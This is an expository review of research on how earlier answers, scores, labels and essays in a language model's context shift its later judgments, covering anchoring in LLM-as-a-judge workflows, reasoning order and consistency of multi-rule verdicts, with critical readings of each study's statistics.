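The two conversations differ only in one token, the first answer, so any shift in the second answer comes from it. A positive κ means the first answer shifted the second in the same direction. Some of that shift is just coherence, because someone who thinks chess is a sport has more reason to call it physically demanding. But Armstrong supplied the first answer regardless of what the model believed, so the result also shows how a mistaken first answer would spread to later ones.

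Having said "Yes" rather than "No" shifts each model's internal activity. The shifts for different questions shared a component, a single direction that Armstrong could remove. Removing it left at most 15% of the effect in the 19 models trained to follow instructions, while removing a random direction left at least 75%. In all but one of those models, removing the shared direction hardly harmed the prediction of ordinary text, as long as Armstrong left the first token unchanged. But it changed the answers that two of the models gave to questions asked on their own.

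The models differed more in how this signal affected their later answers. Armstrong pushed their internal activity a fixed amount toward an earlier "Yes" and checked whether a later "Yes" became more or less likely. In three base models, which had no training to follow instructions, the push made a later "Yes" less likely for 0% to 21% of questions. In the instruction-tuned versions of the same models, the range was 14% to 49%. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model from Alibaba, it was 96%, and changing only the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) reversed the direction of the effect of the circuit involved. An earlier answer can therefore make a model either more or less likely to give the same answer later.

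### Self-anchoring calibration drift

People often ask a chatbot to elaborate, and the context then fills with the model's own explanations. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tested whether this alone changes the confidence a model reports. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered a question and then four neutral follow-ups such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" For comparison, each model also answered the same question in five fresh sessions. Harshavardhan had expected confidence to rise during the conversations.

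| Model | Change in confidence over a conversation | Change across five fresh sessions | Change over a conversation, open-ended questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.032 | −0.004 | −0.094 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.007 | −0.006 | +0.026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.001 | +0.002 | +0.004 |

Of the three models' changes in confidence, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, only Claude's was statistically significant (p = 0.029), and it went in the opposite direction to the prediction. With three models tested, at least one result this strong would occur by chance about one time in twelve. The study used only 15 questions per model: five factual, five technical and five open-ended. Confidence on the factual and technical questions barely moved because it was already close to 100%, so Claude's result rests almost entirely on the five open-ended questions.

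Harshavardhan also reports calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. GPT-5.2's error rose from 0.355 to 0.629 over the conversation. Gemini's was 0.331 in the first turn and 0.333 in the last, but across the fresh sessions it fell from 0.327 to 0.005. Harshavardhan interprets this drop as a natural improvement that conversation prevents.

This interpretation can't be right, because a fresh session can't benefit from an earlier one. The scoring is a more likely cause. The study marked answers to open-ended questions right or wrong even though these questions have no single correct answer, and it often gave them close to zero for accuracy. If Gemini was almost certain of all 15 answers and the scoring counted the five open-ended ones as wrong, its calibration error would be about 5/15, or 0.333, very close to the reported value. The error would drop to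 almost zero if the scoring later counted the same five as right. Gemini's error also swung between 0.066 and 0.333 from one turn to the next within conversations, which fits unstable scoring better than a steady effect of context.

Harshavardhan's study doesn't contradict the rise in confidence that Kumaran and colleagues found. They calculated confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters, while Harshavardhan used percentages the models reported. One of the follow-ups also asked what the model was most and least confident about, which could lead it to mention doubts. The results are a reason not to assume that every model grows more confident as it rereads its own text, but they are too few to establish a characteristic pattern for Claude, GPT or Gemini.

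### When the earlier text is an essay

A model can also move toward a position it wrote only because someone asked it to. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, had GPT-4o write 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution. The model then rated Putin on four seven-point scales in the same conversation. The prompt described the ratings as an unrelated task and told GPT-4o to base them on its broad knowledge, not the earlier task.

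The ratings followed the essays anyway. On a standardized scale, where 0 is the overall average and 1 is one standard deviation, they averaged 1.04 after favourable essays, −1.03 after hostile ones and about 0 after the essays on statistics. The gap between the favourable and hostile groups was 3.8 times the typical spread within a group. That ratio is far larger than in comparable research on people, but people differ from one another much more than repeated runs of one model do. When the spread is that narrow, even a small shift on the original seven-point scale can produce a large ratio.

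The experiment copies a classic one from psychology. People who write an essay against their own view often move toward the essay's position, mainly when they believe they chose to write it. One explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's beliefs. Lehr and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 900 conversations. In half, they ordered the model to write a particular essay, and in the other half they told it that it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them.

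| Essay | Average rating of Putin, no choice | Average rating of Putin, apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| About statistics | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Hostile | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The essays moved the ratings in both halves, and moved them more when the model appeared to have a choice. Lehr and colleagues argue that text in the context would tend to pull later text in the same direction, but that this pull shouldn't depend on whether the model had a choice. They infer that GPT-4o has a functional analog of a human self, though not consciousness. To check whether the freely chosen essays were just more persuasive, they had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 political essays on quality and positivity. Controlling for these ratings did not noticeably reduce the effect of choice.

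Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, disagree. They repeated the first study three times and varied whether GPT-4o wrote the essay or received it in the user's message. The ratings shifted toward the essay's position in every version, even when the user supplied all the text. Dissonance could explain the shift only if the model treated its own essay differently from someone else's, and they conclude that general sensitivity to context is enough to explain the results. Models also react to many arbitrary changes in a prompt, so a reaction to the word "choose" is not in itself evidence of a self.

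Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice in their experiments, so their results do not explain the strongest evidence in the original paper, the difference due to choice. That difference was clear for the favourable essays but small for the hostile ones, where it fell short of significance on the numerical ratings alone (p = 0.07). Lehr and colleagues attribute this to a slight general rise in ratings whenever the model had a choice, which they say hid part of the effect. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, they answer that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and they offer new data against the critics' evidence.

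The difference between a single-letter answer and an essay can explain why Cummins and colleagues appear to contradict the attribution control in the latitude experiment, where an answer from another model had no detectable effect. A single letter contains no argument, so the model has little to go on except who gave it, whereas an essay adds pages of one-sided material to the context whoever wrote it. Most written verdicts fall between the two, giving a conclusion and some reasons, and those reasons could influence later judgments even if the prompt attributed the verdict to someone else.

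GPT-4o's ratings changed even when it had been told to write the essay and the prompt had told it to set the essay aside. If a leading request produced the first verdict, telling the model to judge objectively may not remove the slant while that verdict remains in the context. It would be safer for an organisation to ask for the first verdict in neutral terms or leave a slanted one out of the context.

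## Placing an earlier score or label in front of a judge

Anchoring is the pull of a visible score or label on a later judgment. In the classic demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed. They then asked people to estimate the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel had shown 10 and 45 when it had shown 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

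People also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little. A judge that starts from its own first verdict could also adjust too little.

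Scores and labels from an unnamed earlier evaluation influence LLM judges, sometimes a lot. The latitude experiment gave some reason to expect that such scores would influence a model less than its own, since the effect of a visible answer disappeared when the prompt attributed it to another model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, 2026) similarly reports that models are less overconfident about an answer when the prompt presents it as the user's.

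### Random prior scores

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues at the messaging company Infobip, CIKM 2026) reports the largest test. It models a common workflow in which a judge scores a text, sends it back for revision if the score is too low, and scores it again. Software often leaves the old score in the judge's context.

Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4.0 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and answers to factual questions, all of moderate to good quality. Each judge saw each text under three conditions:

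- no information about earlier attempts
- a notice that the text was a revision
- the same notice with an attempt number and a prior score, which the experimenters drew at random from between 0 and 3.99

The text was the same in all three conditions, so a judge that evaluated it independently would give the same average score in each. The experimenters asked for 192,000 evaluations and obtained 185,271 valid scores. The table compares the third condition with the first.

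| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
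| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, with no trend by size among the three Llama models. With the random number present, Claude failed more than one in five of the texts it would otherwise have passed. Claude's interval is wide because the effect varied a lot between texts, and grading the same texts repeatedly doesn't make up for having only 20 of them. Averaged over the judges, the effect was about −0.3 for summaries, factual answers and creative writing, but only −0.05 for code review.

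The scores of good texts have more room to fall than to rise, so they could drop without any anchoring. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 60 combinations of judge and text whose average score in the first condition was between 3.0 and 4.5. The score still fell in 50 of them, by 0.227 on average.

Lowering the score here isn't obviously irrational. The judge had no indication that the prior score was random, and a real score of 1.5 for an earlier draft would be some evidence about the writer. But the judge was supposed to grade only the current text, which it had in front of it.

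The prior scores were also all failing ones, because only texts that fail are judged again in this workflow. So the experiment can't show whether a high prior score would raise ratings. Any sign of an earlier rejection might make these judges harsher, which would be a different effect from moving their ratings toward a particular number.

### Whether the size of the score matters

Kapetanovic and colleagues describe a threshold-like pattern, in which the presence of a prior score matters more than its size. If judges were instead averaging the prior score into their own, a prior score of 1.0 should lower the result more than one of 3.9.

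The paper's clearest evidence comes from GPT-4.1 grading one piece of creative writing, chosen because it showed a strong effect. The average score was 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with a prior score. The probability that the first digit of the model's score would be "4" rose from 7% to 100% when a prior score appeared, and it stayed there whether the prior score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. Llama 3.2 3B showed a much weaker effect, and the two larger Llama models hardly reacted.

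This measurement could easily miss an effect of how high the prior score was. Once the probability of "4" reaches 100%, it can't rise further. GPT-4.1's average score of 4.36 also means it was using decimals, which could have varied with the prior score while the first digit stayed the same.

On another text, a summary about relativity, the size of the prior score clearly mattered. Each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's own score by 0.27, a difference of almost 0.8 between prior scores of 1.0 and 3.9. Its average score fell from 4.25 to 3.82, about a quarter of the way to the average prior score of 2.48. Both results fit a weighted average with roughly a quarter of the weight on the prior score and no threshold. Because each pattern appeared in only one text, the threshold-like pattern is best treated as something that can happen, not as how judges generally respond.

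### Wrong labels on real messages

A shift of 0.4 points may not matter if nobody acts on it. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore studied 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for compliance. People had labeled each message as compliant, drifting from the approved campaign, or prohibited. An older classifier, built on Llama 3 8B, had labeled about half of them correctly.

GPT-4.1 first re-examined the 222 messages that the classifier had got wrong. It corrected 21.62% of them (48 messages) when it could not see the old label and 11.26% (25 messages) when it could. Showing the label also raised the share of messages on which it repeated the classifier's mistake, from 65.77% to 81.53%. The revision notice alone made almost no difference; GPT-4.1 corrected 22.97% of the messages with it.

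The classifier had labeled the other 219 messages correctly. For each of these, the experimenters picked one of the two wrong labels at random and showed it to GPT-4.1 as the earlier verdict. Accuracy fell from 76.26% to 68.49%. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 messages correctly without a label, and it switched to the wrong label it was shown on 17 of them (10.18%). Some of these switches could be ordinary variation between runs, but such variation would also turn some wrong answers into right ones. The number of correct answers fell by a net 17, so chance is unlikely to explain much of the drop.

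A judge can tell whether a label in its context is right only by doing the work again, and the label makes it less likely to act on what it finds. A retained verdict therefore preserves errors as readily as correct answers, as Gemma's visible latitude choices did when it received no advice. The exception is when the judge finds the question easy enough to notice the mistake. Preserving errors matters most when the second look is meant to catch them, as it was for the 222 misclassified messages.

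The messaging experiment never showed GPT-4.1 a correct label. Correct labels would probably have raised its accuracy, so in practice the net effect of showing an earlier verdict depends on how often that verdict is right.

### Telling the judge to reason or to ignore the metadata

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried adding two instructions to GPT-4.1's prompt. One was to analyse the text step by step, one criterion at a time, before scoring. The other was to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notices.

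| Addition to the prompt | Change in score, relativity summary | Old errors corrected, label hidden | Old errors corrected, label shown | Change in accuracy when shown a wrong label (219 messages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.429 | 21.62% | 11.26% | −7.76 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | −0.633 | 36.94% | 22.52% | −5.48 points |
| Warning | −0.457 | 29.73% | 22.52% | 0.00 points |

On the summary, neither addition helped. Reasoning increased the measured anchoring by almost 50%, but only because it raised the score GPT-4.1 gave when there was no metadata, from 4.25 to 4.46. With a prior score in view, GPT-4.1 averaged 3.82 without reasoning and 3.83 with it. This suggests that reasoning made GPT-4.1 more generous and that the prior score cancelled the increase.

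The warning almost eliminated the effect of the prior score's size on GPT-4.1's scores, with the slope falling from 0.27 to −0.01. But GPT-4.1 still scored the text nearly half a point lower when a prior score was present. Anyone who tested the warning only by varying the prior score would have concluded that it worked, because they would have missed this drop.

The warning worked much better on the messages. Showing a wrong label no longer changed accuracy on average, although the interval runs from −5.0 to +4.6 points, so a moderate loss remains possible. Seven of 163 correct verdicts (4.29%) still switched to the wrong label. The judge also still corrected fewer of the classifier's old errors when it could see the label (22.52%, compared with 29.73% when it could not).

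Reasoning helped GPT-4.1 correct more of the classifier's errors, whether or not the label was visible. But on messages the classifier had got right, it lowered accuracy from 76.26% to 68.04% before any label appeared. When a wrong label was then shown, 20 of 149 correct verdicts (13.42%) switched to it. The difference between reasoning and no addition in the last column of the table is well within the margin of error.

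All these results come from GPT-4.1, and the scoring test used a single text, so it makes sense to test a warning on the task at hand before relying on it. Leaving the old score out of the context is simpler, if the workflow allows it.

### When an earlier score can help

These experiments deliberately used prior scores that contained no information, but real prior scores usually contain some. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that seeing earlier scores can help human raters when individual ratings are noisy.

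For this they cite Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026), *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, which supports the narrower point that a person's real past ratings help predict their later ones. Han and colleagues had language models predict how 301 young smokers would rate messages encouraging them to quit. When the prompt included seven of a person's earlier ratings along with their personal details, the best models predicted 45% to 49% of that person's other ratings exactly, on a five-point scale. Without those ratings, no model exceeded 39%. The study didn't show earlier scores to human raters, so it doesn't test whether anchors improve people's ratings.

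The general argument is still sound, and a little algebra shows its limits. Suppose a fresh score misses the truth by a random error that averages zero and has mean square s². An earlier score misses by an independent error with mean square r². If the judge's final score puts weight w on the earlier one, its mean squared error is

(1 − w)²s² + w²r²,

which is smaller than s² when w is below 2s²/(s² + r²). If the two scores are equally good, any weight short of 1 helps, and equal weights cut the mean squared error in half. If the earlier score is typically three times as far from the truth, any weight above 0.2 does harm. GPT-4.1's weight of about a quarter on the relativity summary would then be too much.

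The errors also have to be independent. When a model sees its own earlier verdict, both scores share whatever bias the model has about that text, so combining them makes the judge steadier but doesn't remove the bias.

### Where anchoring happens inside a model

In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) measured anchoring in 11 models, then looked for one identifiable part of a model where it takes place. If there were such a part, developers might be able to remove the effect there.

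They used 100 questions of two kinds. Sixty followed the wheel-of-fortune procedure without the wheel: the model first said whether the number of fjords in Norway was higher or lower than 2,500, for example, and then estimated it. The other 40 put an irrelevant number before the question, such as a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about the weight of a pelican. For the first kind, the strength of anchoring is

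|median after high anchor − median after low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|,

which is 0 if the anchor has no effect and 1 if estimates move as far as the anchors do. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. (The wheel of fortune gives 20/55, or 0.36.) Huang and colleagues counted a question of this kind as anchored if the value was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant, and they used a similar rule for the irrelevant numbers. By this standard, anchoring affected between 22% of questions, for Qwen3 235B with reasoning, and about 61%, for a tiny Qwen model.

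They then traced the effect in Llama 3.1 8B by restoring pieces of its internal activity one at a time and checking how much each changed the estimate. The anchor's number and the words "higher" and "lower" in the question had some influence, all of it in the first half of the network. The model's own first answer, "higher" or "lower", had hardly any. That answer was a sort of written verdict, but here it moved the estimate less than the question that prompted it. The tracing covered only ten questions in one small model.

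Huang and colleagues also tested fixes for anchoring on two small models. Giving a model an extra turn to refine its answer raised the share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 38.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 40% to 48% for Qwen2.5 7B. Having the model first set out its own standard for answering and then reason from it lowered Llama's share to 24.7% but did not lower Qwen's overall share.

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) used a finer method on the same Llama model, a Qwen2.5 7B model, and the base version of each. They ranked the connections between each model's components by how much they helped an irrelevant number compete with the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The most important connections were early in the network in the Llama models, which agrees with Huang and colleagues, but in the middle and later layers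 in the Qwen models. Shallow anchoring may therefore be a feature of Llama and not of language models in general.

Low and high anchors acted through much the same connections within a model, with about two thirds of the top 5% in common. Further training changed which connections mattered most. When Owusu and colleagues kept the top 5% of connections in the base Qwen model at their unanchored values, they undid 92% of a low anchor's effect on the measure. When they chose the connections by their ranking in the instruction-tuned version instead, they undid 29%, so a repair made to one version of a model might well stop working in the next.

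Both studies used factual questions with stray numbers, and neither traced what happens when a judge rereads a verdict. It's also hard to tell how much one part of a prompt influenced an answer. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, repeated the wheel-of-fortune test on six small open models and calculated how much the anchor contributed to the probability of each answer, averaged over every combination of the other parts of the prompt. The models' estimates mostly moved toward the anchor, but the calculated contributions didn't always change with them.

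### Verdicts on other items

Organisations often put many items through one conversation to save money, so a judge may also see its verdicts on other items. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), short for "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments", tested how this affects 12 models. The models answered yes-or-no questions about code ("Is this code production-ready?"), forum comments and meals. Each item came either in a fresh session or after 5 to 50 exchanges about other items, for which Temkit supplied accurate answers. Depending on the history, these answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

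With earlier exchanges in the context, the majority answer over ten runs differed from the majority answer in fresh sessions in 15.3% of cases. The rate was 29.3% for code and 6.4% for meals. Temkit did not measure how often the majority changes with no history, but runs in fresh sessions agreed about 97% of the time, so chance probably explains little of the difference. Answers shifted by an average of 13.5 percentage points on items where a model gave mixed answers in fresh sessions, and by 4.1 points on items where it always gave the same answer. Five earlier exchanges had about as much effect as fifty.

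Temkit concludes that a history pulls the next verdict toward the history's more common answer, and that even a balanced history pushes models toward "no". Its own numbers contradict this for mostly-"no" and balanced histories. For mostly-"no" histories, Temkit defines the bias score as the change in the probability of "no", and the average score is −0.113, so "no" became less likely. "No" also became less likely after balanced histories (−0.101). After mostly-"yes" histories, "yes" became more likely (+0.053), which does fit the conclusion.

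Direct measurements on two of the models agree with this reading. On the code items, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "Yes" a probability of 13% in a fresh session, and Llama 3.2 3B gave it 14%. Every history that Temkit tested raised these probabilities. The bias scores for the same models and items often exceed 0.3 in magnitude, and neither probability could have fallen that far.

The histories seem to have made the judges more lenient, most of all after a run of rejections. Bad code may make the next piece look better by comparison. The accurate examples may also have taught an overly strict judge what should pass. Temkit had classed a third of the code items as clearly good, far more than the two models tended to approve, so some of the changed verdicts were probably corrections.

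The shift was larger when the earlier exchanges were judgments. When Temkit replaced 50 of them with trivia questions, the shift on the code items fell from 0.30 to 0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 0.45 to 0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B.

In a further experiment, three models built up their own history by judging 21 items in a row. They answered "no" steadily more often, which Temkit takes as a sign of drift. But the items were ordered from clearly good to clearly bad, so a perfect judge would have shown the same trend, and the verdicts did not differ significantly from those in fresh sessions.

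Temkit recommends judging each item in a fresh session when the stakes are high, and that advice holds whatever the direction of the effect. If the judge needs examples to apply the right standard, an organisation can include the same set with every item, so that no verdict depends on what came before it.

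## Reasoning before the verdict, and voting over several answers

A judge that reasons in a scratchpad has its own draft conclusion in view when it gives its verdict. It normally writes a new scratchpad for every question, though, so the draft behind one answer isn't there for the next. If r is the reasoning, the chance of a given answer is

p(answer | wording, evidence) = Σ p(r | wording, evidence) × p(answer | wording, evidence, r),

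where the sum runs over every text the model might write as its reasoning. The wording appears in both factors. A slanted question can slant the reasoning as well as the answer drawn from it, so reasoning first could make verdicts less steady across wordings as easily as more.

### Narrower scores after reasoning

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, recorded the probability a judge gave to every possible score instead of only the score it printed. The judges rated chatbot replies from 1 to 9, either immediately or after a brief explanation. On RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3 when it explained first. The spread also narrowed in every other combination of model, question format and dataset for which they report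 it.

This looks like the steadiness that a written verdict is supposed to bring, but it only describes the judge after it has written one particular explanation. The full variance of a score has two parts:

variance = (average variance given the reasoning) + (variance of the average score between different reasonings).

Wang, Zhang and Choi generated one explanation per item, so their figures don't measure how much verdicts vary from one explanation to another. That variation can be large. In Yorke's reruns, a judge that reasoned first changed its verdict far more often than one that gave only a verdict. Reasoning can therefore make a judge more confident in each verdict but less likely to reach the same one again.

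Explaining first also tended to make the scores less accurate. When Wang, Zhang and Choi used the probability-weighted average score, judges without reasoning did better in 30 of 40 comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on RewardBench, for example, was 72.7% with an explanation and 79.3% without, though GPT-4o's barely differed (87.4% and 88.0%). The researchers think an uncertain judge loses that uncertainty once it commits to one line of argument. Small models did need the reasoning when they had to name the better of two replies directly. All the judges date from 2024 or earlier and wrote only short explanations, so the accuracy result may not apply to newer models that reason at length.

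### Verdict first or explanation first

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) is the largest test of whether contested judgments depend on the order of reasoning and verdict. It used 2,939 dilemmas posted in early 2025 on a Reddit forum where strangers decide who is in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote nearly 30,000 altered versions. Four other models then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or whether information was missing.

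The standard prompt asked for the verdict and then a one-paragraph explanation. On 100 unaltered dilemmas, van Nuenen and Sachdeva also asked for the explanation first, which changed 22.8% of the verdicts. They tried two further prompts: one put the instructions in the system message, and the other gave the dilemma with no instructions.

| Model | Three identical runs not unanimous | Changed: explanation first | Changed: instructions in system message | Changed: no instructions |
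|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 8.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55% |

The comparison with repeated runs is rough because the two figures come from different sets of dilemmas. The 8.3% comes from the full set, where most dilemmas had a fairly clear answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose the 100 dilemmas in equal numbers from four verdict categories, which gave extra weight to contested ones. Repeated runs would probably disagree more often on those, and a change of order would matter less on a typical dilemma. Each model was also tested on only 100 dilemmas, so the gap between GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek in the explanation-first column could be due to chance, though the gap between Claude and Qwen is too wide for that.

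Moving the instructions into the system message changed as many verdicts as explaining first did, even though it gave the models no extra room to think. Much of the order effect may therefore be these models' ordinary sensitivity to prompt layout. Even GPT-4.1, the most consistent model on identical prompts, changed 39% of its verdicts when the instructions were moved.

The last column is less reliable because a separate model sorted free-form advice into the five categories. In a check on 59 answers, that model agreed with one human rater only 48% of the time and with another only 56%.

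Order also affected who got the blame. On the 100 unaltered dilemmas, the models blamed only one side in 71.0% of cases when they gave the verdict first and 67.2% when they explained first. With the instructions in the system message, the figure was 78.8%. For a larger sample of 1,200 original and altered dilemmas, the published totals imply that explaining first and moving the instructions together produced 940 verdicts clearing a narrator whom the same model had blamed under the standard prompt, and 295 blaming a narrator it had cleared.

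None of this shows which order gives steadier verdicts. A fair test would reword the same dilemmas under both orders and compare how often the verdicts flip, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva report only how often the two orders produce different verdicts.

### Uncertain cases change most

The study gives a better guide to which verdicts will change. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked each model about 200 dilemmas 15 times and measured its uncertainty as

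NE = −(1 / log 5) Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict k, out of five possible verdicts. This normalized entropy is 0 when every run agrees, 0.43 when the runs split evenly between two verdicts, and 1 when all five are equally common.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva calculated the uncertainty from 14 runs and counted changes against the one they had left out, to avoid using the same run for both. Uncertainty predicted how often the altered versions would change a verdict, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. The fitted chance of a change was 15% to 25% at an entropy of about 0.05 and 35% to 55% at 0.4, depending on the model.

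Repeating a question a few times is therefore a quick check that can reveal an unstable verdict, but agreement across the repeats doesn't guarantee stability. Even nearly unanimous verdicts changed about one time in five when the account was altered. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, while retelling the same events from a different point of view changed 24.3%.

### Turning reasoning on in newer models

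Users can switch reasoning on or off in recent models without changing the model. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, used this switch to test five model families on 100 moral scenarios, asking each question three times in each mode and taking the majority answer. In both modes, the model had to print its verdict before a short justification, so it reasoned before the verdict only in thinking mode.

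| Model | Verdicts changed by thinking | Average reasoning length (tokens) | Paraphrase pairs with matching verdicts, instant | Paraphrase pairs with matching verdicts, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 33 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 532 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 84 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 912 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 9% | 2,639 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

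These changes are small compared with those from reordering the prompt, and some are probably noise, since a model's three answers to the same scenario disagreed for up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. Many of the scenarios are also textbook cases, such as the trolley problem, for which a model may have learned a standard answer. Claude's answers hardly changed, but it also reasoned very little, using 33 tokens (words or parts of words), which is a sentence or two. Gemini's "instant" setting still allowed a little reasoning because Google offers no way to switch it off completely.

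The paraphrase results matter most for the remedy, and reasoning did not improve them. No model became more consistent, and two were each consistent on one fewer pair. Madur concludes that these models are much more robust to rewording than older ones. That may be true, but the test had only ten pairs, and a model that contradicts itself on a fifth of such pairs would still pass all ten about one time in nine. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared rewording with plain repetition for 25 judges and found that judges agreed with themselves less after rewording on almost every task.

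Reasoning first did make the models treat people who differed only in a trait such as nationality or religion more uniformly. Each of ten scenarios came in three versions that varied only such a trait. The number of scenarios with conflicting verdicts fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for GPT-5.5 and Qwen, and stayed at one for the other two models. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since it amounts to only four fewer conflicts across the five models.

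Madur also reports that thinking increased agreement among the models on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed in instant mode. The average number of model pairs in agreement rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. Some rise is likely even if thinking does nothing useful, because Madur picked those scenarios for their disagreement, and any random change would tend to reduce it. On the other 79 scenarios, all the models had agreed in instant mode, but with thinking, a model dissented on four of them.

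Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four models built to reason at length, on their sample of 1,200 dilemmas. The overall flip rate was 19.4%, not far below the rates when the prompt changed in ordinary models. Their verdicts agreed across prompts on 76.2% of dilemmas where the models never rechecked their conclusion, and on 37.9% of those where they rechecked under every prompt. Different models tended to recheck on the same dilemmas, which suggests that hard cases prompted both the rechecking and the changed verdicts, so rechecking probably didn't cause the instability.

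### One rule at a time or a whole ruleset

Organisations often want a judge to apply many rules at once, and writing out a verdict on each rule seems a natural way to keep the overall verdict consistent with them. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested this at Princeton with six judges, 500 conversations and 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's public guidelines for its models. The rules ranged from "Be warm" to "Do not encourage self-harm".

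Each judge checked every rule in a separate query and also judged the whole ruleset in one. Liao and colleagues scored a violation as 1, "unsure" as ½ and no violation as 0. A judge is inconsistent on a conversation if

verdict on the ruleset ≠ highest of its verdicts on the single rules,

since breaking any one rule breaks the set. In one case, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it saw that rule alone, and found no violation when it saw all 57.

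When a judge had to write a verdict on every rule and then an overall verdict in the same response, the overall verdict almost never contradicted the list. But it often contradicted the verdicts the judge gave when asked about each rule in a separate query. So the written list did constrain the overall verdict, but the judges assessed the individual rules differently when they considered them together. They were almost always more lenient, and the shift was statistically significant for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge.

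The rate of inconsistency rose from roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Part of that rise is expected because each added rule is another chance for a false alarm. If a judge raised a false alarm in 2% of single-rule checks, independently, at least one would occur in 4% of conversations with two rules and 68% with 57. False alarms may also explain some of the leniency, if a judge that sees only "Be creative" looks too hard for a failure. The study has no correct answers to compare against, so we can't tell which verdicts were right.

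Structured reasoning did not reliably help. Requiring a rule-by-rule list, instead of asking for an overall verdict, reduced inconsistency in three judges (Olmo-3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.6 Luna) and increased it in two (Muse-Glimmer-30B and Claude Haiku 5.5).

Further training worked better. Liao and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for certain outputs, to bring Gemma 4 31B's verdicts on the whole ruleset into line with its earlier verdicts on single rules. On conversations it had not trained on, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The training changed 36.4% of the overall verdicts but only 3.7% of the single-rule verdicts, and the model's reasoning grew by more than a third. The training made the model stricter by design, and Liao and colleagues point out that they could equally have trained its single-rule verdicts to match the lenient overall ones.

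Rewriting the rules also helped, without changing the judge. Two automatically revised rulesets spelled out exceptions and said which rules take priority. With these rulesets, judgments became consistent for about a fifth of conversations and inconsistent for 4%.

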